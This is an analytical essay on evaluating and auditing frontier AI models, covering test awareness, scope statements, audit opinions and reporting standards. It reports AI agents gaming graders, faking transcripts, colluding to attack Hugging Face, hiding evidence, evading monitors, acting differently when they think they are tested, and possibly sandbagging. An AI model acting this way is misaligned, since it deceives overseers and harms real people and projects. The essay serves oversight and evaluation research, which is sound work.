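There is some direct evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes adding one line to a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. The line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

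Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10 percent of runs across a larger set of such traps, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. The author suspects that the low score on the traps is misleading and that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5 does. The experiments took only a couple of days, and the author calls the results very tentative. They are a reason to test more models this way, but they don't settle how Fable 5.2 behaves.

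Anthropic found a smaller effect on Mythos 5's answers about its own actions. Researchers paused the PyPI transcript and asked the model whether those actions could cause real harm. It acknowledged that they could in 13 percent of its answers, compared with 27 percent when the researchers described the answer as a private note.

### When the model thinks the harm is not real

A model that believes it is in a simulation may behave worse than usual because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the institute's July 2026 incident, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute later replayed the situation in simulations to find out why the model did this.

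In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

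Anthropic's experiments on the PyPI incident support this. Researchers showed the outputs Mythos 5 had received during the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such signs at only about 1 percent of its actions. In another experiment, researchers gave the model stronger evidence that the internet was real when it was about to commit to uploading the package. This raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged that the internet might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still went ahead in about 45 percent of runs, roughly as often as before.

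But Mythos 5's beliefs did affect its behavior when there was no room for doubt. After the researchers added a line stating outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet, the model never continued with the original upload, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Some misbehaviour in simulations may be harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that if a test is recognisably artificial, for example because messages from supposed humans read like a language model's writing, the model is right to conclude that it is in a simulation, and its actions are less worrying. Evaluators can reasonably discount such cases somewhat, but they have less reason to dismiss them, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation will do the same things to real people.

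The same uncertainty affects good results. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the replays, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The improvement may come from better training or from the models recognising the evaluation.

### Whether such tests are still worth running

Apollo Research declined to draw a conclusion about Claude 4.6's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. In a coverage table, that outcome belongs with the checks that produced neither a pass nor a fail.

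Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, which the *Sabotage Risk Report* quotes, takes a more optimistic view. It acknowledges that awareness has a moderate effect on the model's behaviour, mainly on its willingness to help with misuse. But Anthropic does not think this is "preventing us from learning about important alignment issues". It gives several reasons:

- Researchers suppressed internal activity that could lead the model to believe it was in a test. They ran most of the evaluations that Anthropic relies on both with and without this change.
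- They made test scenarios more realistic by using Claude Code's actual instructions and tools, and by basing some scenarios on real work inside the company.
- They also examined data from real use, both inside Anthropic and in a trial with outside users.
- Opus 4.6 still made careless mistakes, such as getting dates wrong and deleting files by accident. Anthropic doubts that such a model could hide a dangerous goal consistently across so many tests.

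Suppressing a model's internal signs of test awareness is a good approach because it lets researchers measure the effect of that awareness instead of guessing at it. This method also needs a positive control, such as a model known to behave well only in tests, to show that suppression stops a model from recognising tests. Data from real use avoids the problem, but ordinary use may seldom include the situations that matter most, such as an impossible task combined with an unexpected internet connection.

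Apollo and Anthropic could both be right, since Apollo was judging what its own tests could show and Anthropic was judging a larger body of evidence. But that evidence also had a gap. An early version of Opus 4.6 was involved in the January 2026 break-in, which Anthropic found only in August. The break-in does not refute the risk report, which argued mainly that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and allowed for rare misbehaviour in untested situations. It does show that more realistic tests would not have been enough, because the relevant transcript already existed and nobody had examined it for this kind of behaviour.

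In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) created test runs that the models could not reliably distinguish from real use. They still list evaluation awareness and the range of scenarios among the limitations.

Simulated tests can find serious problems. UK AISI ran simulated cybersecurity evaluations of GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities to deceive developers and carried out forbidden attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A model's awareness that it is being tested mainly makes clean results less reliable. In other tests, UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out an effect of evaluation awareness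 and had tested only a limited number of scenarios.

### When fewer warning signs are a bad sign

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol considers what it would mean if bad behaviour disappeared from test results. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating made METR's main measurement, the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, almost meaningless. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

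METR focused on the model's capabilities, not its alignment. But OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had tried to deceive people or get around restrictions, and had told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared these incidents, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer signs of such behaviour, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

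In this argument, visible misbehaviour serves as a natural positive control. As long as the monitors catch some of it, their users know that the monitors work to some extent. If the monitors stop catching anything, either the models now behave better or the monitors no longer detect their misbehaviour. Running the same monitors on an older model known to cheat would show whether the monitors had stopped working altogether, but not whether a newer model had learned to evade them.

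The reassurance also covers only the kinds of misbehaviour the monitors have caught. A model can cheat openly on programming tasks and still hide something else well. METR's inference is therefore strongest if a model with worse tendencies would be about as bad at hiding them. This is plausible for GPT-5.6 Sol because even its attempts at concealment were discovered.

This may not hold for later models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. METR argues that checking whether a model has merely become better at evading monitors requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which evaluators do not get in a traditional pre-release test.

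## Scope statements and the limits of an auditor's opinion

Evaluators seldom get all the access they want, and nobody can tell from a clean result how much they got. They have to explain this in a *scope statement*, the part of a report where they set out what they examined, under what conditions, and what they left out. The online shop's contractor could have written one like this:

| Item | Entry |
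|---|---|
| System and version | Customer-service agent, version 2.3, running in a test copy of the shop |
| Safeguards | Cap on refund size switched on; filter for abusive messages switched off |
| Period | 3 and 4 March; the shop changed the agent's instructions on 9 March |
| Access | The chat window and the agent's files; no records of real conversations |
| Methods | 200 planned automated checks, all in English; one analyst reviewed the alarms |
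| Effort | Two working days |
| Exclusions | No judgment on refunds (40 checks timed out) or on keeping customers' data apart (30 never run); no voice or Spanish |
| Who chose them | The shop asked for English only; the other gaps came from faults in the test set-up |
| Redactions | The shop removed the payment provider's name, which does not affect the conclusions |

The dates matter because the agent that customers now use differs slightly from the one the contractor scanned. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) limited its opinion to the versions of the report dated 11 February and 3 March. It promised to update the review if later changes to the public version materially affected that opinion. Without the dates, a company could rewrite its report and keep citing the same review.

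The entry on safeguards can affect how to interpret both clean and bad results. If the agent was tested with the refund cap on, a clean result does not show what it would do if someone got around the cap. A bad result from a test with a filter off may overstate the danger to customers.

Readers also need to know who chose what to exclude, because the people who run a system often know where its weak points are. Suppose a company has ten systems, and there is a 20 percent chance that one of them has a serious fault. An evaluator examines nine of them with a method that detects 90 percent of serious faults, and finds nothing. If the evaluator skipped the tenth at random, the chance of a fault drops to 4.5 percent. If the company knew of any fault and kept the evaluator away from it, the chance is still 20 percent. A reader who considered these two cases equally likely before seeing the result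 should estimate the chance at about 13 percent.

### "No evidence" and "we would probably have found it"

An auditor who never looked for a problem can truthfully write "we found no evidence of it". The statement "we tested for it and would probably have found it" is more useful because it includes a claim about the test's sensitivity, which others can check and might find to be wrong.

Real statements often fall between the two. One of the main claims METR (2026) lists from Anthropic's risk report for Opus 4.6 is that the company's alignment assessment "found no evidence of" dangerous goals. Anthropic says it based this claim on simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal activity, monitoring of pilot use, and outside testing. This shows that Anthropic looked for such goals, but not how likely it was to find them if they existed.

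A fuller statement would include the result of Anthropic's test of its own automated audit: "We found no dangerous goals. The same kind of audit caught 7 of 10 unusual behaviours that we had told an older model to show." This is less comforting, but it helps readers judge how much the audit might have missed.

### METR's report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is one of the broadest outside assessments of AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make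 it very hard to shut down.

By that definition, an agent that works under supervision but slips bad advice into its answers is not a rogue deployment, because people know it is running. METR's limit on how robust a rogue deployment could be therefore does not apply to that kind of harm.

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR published it in May with a warning that rogue deployments would probably become much more robust in the coming months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI's knowledge, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The attack is consistent with METR's conclusion, because METR had assessed earlier models and assumed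 that the company was actively investigating. But quoting that conclusion in July without its dates would have misled people.

Readers also cannot always tell which model the conclusion applies to, because METR let companies anonymise information about themselves. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) points out that METR does not reveal whether it tested Claude Mythos Preview.

METR's assessment includes "noteworthy absences of evidence". METR knows of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the companies would have noticed such a case and told METR. The evidence that they would have noticed is mixed. Companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but a METR researcher playing a rogue model inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the monitors with modest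 effort. The monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes, and current models do their hardest thinking in writing that monitors can read. The absence of known cases is therefore decent evidence against clumsy attempts to gain power, but weaker evidence against careful ones. METR has no comparable test of whether companies report everything they notice.

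The report opens with a redaction statement, in which METR says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the redactions it notes. METR acknowledges that this involved judgment calls. Companies removed several details that supported its main claims without METR noting the removals, and METR set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly to protect its working relationships with the companies.

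Even a perfectly reliable redaction statement covers only what a company showed METR and then removed. It can't cover what the company never showed.

Companies could also leave the project silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. Four took part to the end, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth started and left. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, the published results will make the industry look better than it is. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and some companies might never have joined without the option to leave silently. A future report could at least give how many companies started, without naming those that dropped out.

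In return, METR got more editorial independence than in its earlier work. The companies could redact their own information but had no right to approve the report. METR considers its access deep enough to state a limit on the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". That judgment seems fair for the narrow question of rogue deployments in early 2026, as long as the companies gave METR accurate information.

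### Six days at OpenAI

METR had a narrower brief when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how OpenAI gave its agents hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how to fool the program that would score their work.

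Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed with the company on seven questions. These covered which models took part, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, any concealment, and how they collaborated. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out:

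- whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- how far the security breach went, and whether agents used the same message board to attack anyone else;
- how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were.

OpenAI has publicly described some of the events these exclusions leave out. Its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise the company's own infrastructure after 13 July.

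The investigators also barely examined the first eleven days of the period they had permission to cover. OpenAI chose 26 June as the start date because, by its account, that was when a model first gained administrator access to the repository, but almost all the transcripts the investigators read were from 7 July or later. Two shorter accounts, Fortune's and the Redwood investigator's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), give the period as 7 to 13 July, so their readers would not learn that the earlier days were in scope.

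The investigators' data improved over their three visits. For the first two, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. That sample was useful for studying the attack, but it couldn't show what share of the agents joined it. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check how complete their data was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so the data included a little over 90 percent of the activity itself.

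This is a good way to measure coverage, and it gives the figure a clear denominator. The figure covers only the message board, though. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiment, and the investigators studied only those that had used the board.

The investigators also acknowledged the limits of their search for faked transcripts. Some agents had learned to fake entries in their own transcripts so that they appeared to run one command while running another. An automated search found 96 transcripts with such fakes, all of them small and obvious tests. A skilful fake might leave no trace, and the search had missed some fakes that the investigators already knew about. They still doubted that there were many skilful fakes, because they would have expected to see some of intermediate quality too. This inference is reasonable if agents get better at faking gradually, but weaker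 if one good trick is enough.

The investigators were less sure about their own AI assistant. There was too much text for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. The same model had supplied about 5 percent of the attackers, and its analysis often adopted the agents' point of view. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had been plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not notice the model lying, but wrote that they were "not confident we would have detected it". In a future investigation, they could add invented transcripts containing known misconduct and check whether the model reports it accurately.

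### Who set the terms

Some readers objected that OpenAI had too much control over the investigation for it to be called independent. The company chose the dates, excluded the most awkward questions and could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the work. It could also decline to invite the same people again. The investigators could not question the research model that made up about 95 percent of the attackers. OpenAI had also cut off its own researchers' access to that model.

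In the investigators' defence, nearly all of this criticism relies on facts they published themselves. They disclosed that they took no fee but used free computing credits worth roughly $400,000. They marked a place where OpenAI had removed context about the research model's training, and explained that OpenAI had limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They also admitted that they made some judgment calls partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, the second time to fill gaps in the data that the investigators had pointed out.

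Disclosure lets readers discount a conclusion, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. The narrow terms weaken the main findings only slightly, because the messages and transcripts show that hundreds of agents joined an attack, whatever happened in May or late July. They weaken any reassurance much more, because a reader cannot conclude from this investigation that the behaviour was isolated or that OpenAI has fixed its safeguards.

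For those questions, the public has OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, in which the company says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings. METR and Redwood did not see that report before publication or check its claims, so their work should not add to its credibility.

Companies can give evaluators a stronger position. When Anthropic commissioned a review of an earlier risk report, it shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR (2025) could comment on the redactions as well as the argument. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose more general terms, under which evaluators would work inside a company continuously, with the same access as employees who do similar work. The company would have to give a specific reason for refusing any request. It could redact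 sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter and take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body.

These terms would have addressed much of the criticism of the OpenAI investigation. It would also help to list refused requests in the public scope statement, at least by category, so that readers know what the evaluators asked for and did not get. So far, practice falls well short of the proposal. Charnock and colleagues count two embedded assessments, and the one at Anthropic consisted of a single METR employee testing some of the company's monitoring systems for three weeks.

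### A review of DeepMind's safety case

Outsiders can also examine a company's safety argument without inside access to the company. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and how people are using it. Its evaluations suggested that the model lacked these abilities.

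*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the kind that engineers use for dangerous machinery. Six people each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They read the safety case separately, to avoid influencing one another, and then went through it claim by claim, looking for reasons each might fail. They also drew up their own model of the system, worked out ways it could cause harm, and wrote three counter-arguments. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

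Many of the reviewers' findings concern scope. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it as research. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own thresholds, such as losses of more than a billion dollars from a single incident. The evaluations mainly tested the model by itself, but a working agent has memory, tools and permissions that could make up for abilities the model lacks.

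One of the three counter-arguments concerns the evaluations. It has six parts:

1. The model may have deliberately underperformed. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did not rule it out, so the scores show the least the model can do, not the most.
2. The tests of situational awareness are narrow. Nine of the eleven check whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests.
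3. Only two of the five stealth tests give meaningful support to DeepMind's claim, and two others are weak evidence against it.
4. Testing a model from the outside cannot show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough. In other industries, engineers may have to show that the probability of such a failure is around one in a billion.
5. The tests measure what the model does, not what it understands. A model that understood its situation and chose not to act on it would get the same score as one that understood nothing.
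6. DeepMind gives no argument for relying almost entirely on behavioural tests. Safety engineers usually combine testing with other evidence, such as formal analysis and operating experience.

The points about narrow tests and the stealth results are the most useful because they are specific to this safety case and DeepMind could address them with better tests. No set of AI evaluations could meet the one-in-a-billion standard, which by the rule of three would take about three billion independent tests without a failure. That is a good reason not to rest a safety case on testing alone, but the standard doesn't help distinguish a good evaluation from a poor one.

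Barrett and colleagues conclude that the evaluations give moderate support to the claim that the model lacked the abilities these particular tasks measured, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the stealth and awareness that would matter in real use. This is the same as the difference between finding no evidence of an ability and showing that the evaluation would probably have found it if it existed.

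The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, which a research paper doesn't need to meet. They did not know whether DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision. Some of the faults they list are departures from the format of Assurance 2.0, a framework Bloomfield helped create, and these matter less than the gaps in evidence. They praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and consider its shortcomings typical of the field.

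DeepMind's part in the review was small. It clarified what its main claim meant before the work began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. DeepMind had already raised several of the reviewers' objections itself, including doubts about whether its tests were too specific and about its small, noisy human comparison groups. The reviewers complain that DeepMind listed these doubts without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why that risk was acceptable.

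### How financial auditors handle missing evidence

Financial auditors have had to deal with missing evidence for much longer than AI auditors have. International Standard on Auditing 705 sets out what a financial auditor must do when they cannot give a company's accounts a clean opinion. The required response depends on the kind of problem and how widely it affects the accounts.

| Problem | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
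|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An error is *material* if it could influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. It is *pervasive* if, for example, it affects many parts or a substantial proportion of the accounts. In a *qualified opinion*, the auditor approves the accounts "except for" a stated matter. In a *disclaimer*, the auditor gives no opinion and explains why.

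AI audits have no equivalent of the bottom row. An auditor might qualify the opinion if a fire destroyed the records of one small warehouse, but would have to disclaim if it destroyed most of the company's records, even with no sign that anything was wrong. The shop's contractor was closer to the second situation, having learned nothing about refunds or customers' data, but had no equivalent phrase to use instead of "0 findings".

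The standard also says what auditors must do if managers restrict an audit after it has begun. The auditor must first ask them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor must raise the matter with those who oversee them and try to get the evidence by other means. If this fails and the missing evidence could hide a pervasive problem, the auditor must resign where practicable and lawful, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. A related standard generally forbids auditors to accept a job as an audit if they can see from the start that management's restrictions will force them to disclaim an opinion.

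By that reasoning, METR and Redwood could agree to answer seven questions about what the agents did, but on the terms they had, they could not have agreed to audit OpenAI's handling of the whole incident. The title of their report describes only the narrower job.

### Levels of assurance

A scope statement can run to several pages, and most readers want something shorter. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditors have to trust what the company tells them.

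| Level | What the auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for the most advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | Assess risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
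| AAL-3 | Take still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Below the top level, a clean report always assumes some honesty on the company's part. In the OpenAI investigation, the investigators could request data but not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they relied on the company's word that nobody had redacted the transcripts. They noticed no sign of redaction, which is some evidence that there was none, though a careful redaction would be hard to spot.

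The levels would help a buyer tell a deep audit from a shallow one, but the buyer would still need the scope statement and a measured detection rate. A high level mainly reduces the chance that the company has misled the auditors, but the tests can be weak even when the company is honest.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them stops being true. The conclusions of the shop's scan would have lapsed on 9 March, when the shop changed the agent's instructions.

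### Whether AI auditors should have a formal "no opinion"

Some evaluators already decline to give an opinion. Apollo Research did so when Claude 4.6 kept remarking that it was being tested. But each evaluator uses its own wording, and a company can easily leave a paragraph of doubts out of its summary. A standard phrase would be harder to leave out and easier for a buyer or regulator to act on. It would also discourage restrictions on auditors, since a company that kept them away from its safeguards would get a public "no opinion" on those safeguards instead of no mention of them.

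The most serious objection to disclaimers of opinion is that auditors might have to use them every time. Nobody can get enough evidence to state that an advanced AI system is safe in general, so an honest overall opinion would nearly always be a disclaimer, and readers would soon ignore it. AI auditors could avoid this by giving a separate opinion on each claim. This would depart from financial practice, where an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole cannot approve parts of them in the same report. The reason for that rule also applies to AI, because a company could quote the favourable opinions and leave out the rest. Auditors would therefore need to require companies to publish the opinions together.

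For the OpenAI investigation, the result might look like this:

| Question | Opinion |
|---|---|
| Did agents work together on the attack? | Yes |
| Did any agent erase its past actions from its transcript by 13 July? | Probably not, though a successful attempt might have left no trace |
| Did the AI model that did the analysis mislead the investigators? | No opinion: they could not be confident of detecting it |
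| Did OpenAI's safeguards work as intended? | Not examined: outside the agreed questions |

The last two answers need different labels because they have different remedies. Better methods might settle whether the analysis model was misleading, but OpenAI would have to agree to let auditors examine its safeguards.

An auditor who has found something embarrassing could also issue "no opinion" to avoid losing the client. Financial auditors face the same temptation, and their standards limit it by requiring them to explain what evidence was missing. AI auditors could also decide in advance when they will decline to give an opinion.

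AI companies can usually choose whether to be audited. A company that must file audited accounts cannot avoid a disclaimer of opinion by dismissing the auditor, but an AI company that took part in METR's pilot could have withdrawn without anyone outside finding out. As long as that is possible, the companies most likely to receive a "no opinion" are also the most likely to leave before the auditors can publish it.

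## Reporting standards, legal duties and objections to them

Since 2025, researchers have published several templates for reporting AI evaluations, and lawmakers have made some reporting mandatory. Most of these templates and laws cover what an evaluator did and found, though a few of their reporting fields also show what the evaluator left out.

### Five sets of reporting rules

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The criteria apply to model reports, the documents in which developers describe their safety testing of a new model. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel et al., 2025) proposes a template for any kind of AI audit that concentrates on context, such as who the auditors were, what access they had and who paid them.

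*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that gathers published benchmark results and shows, next to the scores, which details are missing. Kaur's paper on red-team evaluations includes a 22-field template for tests that find nothing. An evaluator completes it separately for each model and each category of harm.

NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, in January 2026. An international network of government bodies that evaluate AI has since built on it in NAAIMES (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators with more specific advice on matters such as drawing out a model's full abilities.

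| Standard | Fields that bear on untested regions | What can still go missing |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Items run, and items in the full test if different; "safety mitigations active during testing"; results from "alternative testing conditions" | Any risk for which the developer reports no benchmark |
| Audit Cards | "Limitations"; "Access and resources"; "obsolescence criteria", the changes that would make the findings out of date | A count of unfinished checks; a measured detection rate |
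| Evaluation Cards | Every undisclosed field, shown as missing | Any risk for which nobody has built a benchmark |
| Kaur's template | "Event count"; "Elicitation rate" against a positive control; "Distributional coverage" | Checks that crashed; whether the model recognised the test |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Guidance on limiting claims to what the benchmark supports | Red teaming and anything else that is not an automated benchmark |

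Unusually, STREAM's field on alternative conditions gives developers credit for admitting a gap. A report gets partial credit for stating explicitly that nobody tested the model under different conditions, and full credit if it also explains why. Another criterion requires the developer to state which scores would "rule out" a dangerous ability. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60 percent on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence that a model cannot troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert, because science undergraduates score 60 percent. A higher score would only mean that the model needed more testing.

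Kaur's final field covers harms that may be too rare for any affordable benchmark to detect. For these, Kaur wants evaluators to state that a clean result cannot show the model is safe, and to say what other evidence they rely on.

STREAM applies to each evaluation that a developer reports, so an evaluation that never took place is not graded. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records, for example, that Anthropic's evaluations at the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5 prioritised biological risks, and that neither Anthropic nor outsiders evaluated chemical ones. A report on the biological tests could do well on most of STREAM's criteria even though no chemical tests were run. The Institute noticed the gap because it compared every company against the same list of risks.

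### How much developers report

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to grade three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives to one another, so the comparison used 23. Sixteen of those were met at least partly by at least one report, and the other seven by none.

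Individual evaluations scored worse. The best-documented one in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best-documented in the Claude report met 11 of 23. None of the three reports included an example question, a full account of how the evaluators drew out the model's abilities, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

All three reports predate STREAM, so these figures describe the companies' reporting practices rather than their compliance with the standard. Reed and colleagues also helped write the standard, though they sent their grades to the companies for comment before finalising them.

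One of their examples shows how a missing detail can make a weak test's result seem reassuring. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59 percent on a version of a virology test in which each question has one right answer. The test's creators later ran both models on their recommended version, which requires a model to pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The first version may have been too easy to show the improvement. OpenAI stated which version it used, but readers would also have needed to know how that choice affected the result.

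Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each feature 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. Reporting of limitations averaged 1.30, and 18 reports mentioned at least some. Reporting of access and resources averaged only 0.35, with 13 reports giving no information and the other seven giving minimal information. No report stated what would make its findings out of date. Readers of most of these reports could therefore learn that the evaluation had limits, but not how much time the evaluators had or when to stop relying on the findings.

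The largest survey, by Reuel and colleagues, covers 101,955 results from 5,816 models. They grouped these into about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. Of these combinations, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2 percent of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had no second measurement to compare.

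They also found that the median benchmark had only 10.7 percent of the documentation in their scheme, or 3 of 28 fields. Much of that documentation comes from summary cards that another system generates automatically. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card, so the median benchmark almost certainly lacks one. A blank field in this collection means only that the software found nothing, since a benchmark's creators may have documented it thoroughly in a paper that the software never processed.

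Kaur's own review, which is small and preliminary, covered nine public documents on advanced models. It found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact number of trials. None of the documents gave the information needed to tell how far similar prompts had produced similar results. Without that information, a reader cannot work out how many independent trials a run of 520 prompts with no harmful cases is equivalent to.

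### Results before and after safeguards

A model can get a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge because it lacks the knowledge or because its safeguards stopped it from answering. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, want developers to separate the two by testing each model twice. The first test uses a version that does not refuse requests, and the second uses the version that customers get, with its training to refuse and its filters in place. The results can combine in four ways:

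| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous abilities | Refuses reliably | Probably safe to release, even with public weights |
| No dangerous abilities | Often complies | May be safe now, but later models will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous abilities | Refuses reliably | May be safe behind a controlled service, but not with public weights |
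| Dangerous abilities | Often complies | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

A developer that tests only the protected version cannot tell the first row from the third. Both produce a clean report, but in the third row the danger returns if someone steals the model, retrains it or finds a way around the filters. Testing only the unprotected version does not show whether the safeguards work.

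Bowen and colleagues reviewed company practice, mostly in reports from 2024, and found that few developers reported results for models both with and without safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the protected model. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models but did not state how often it still refused requests. Meta described one set of tests as "without guardrails", though the models still refused some requests. OpenAI's report on o1 compared both versions in detail. Outside evaluators mostly tested protected models, possibly because they had no access to others.

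Refusals can distort a score. SecureBio, which builds tests of biological knowledge, reports that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35 to 90 percent of the questions in some of its test sets. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of the questions and answers 80 percent of the rest correctly. If refusals count as wrong answers, its score is 8 percent, which looks like ignorance. SecureBio's correction for refusals would raise the score to 80 percent, but that score depends on only a tenth of the questions, which may be easier or less sensitive than the others. Either score should appear with the number of refusals, which STREAM asks for where refusals affected the test.

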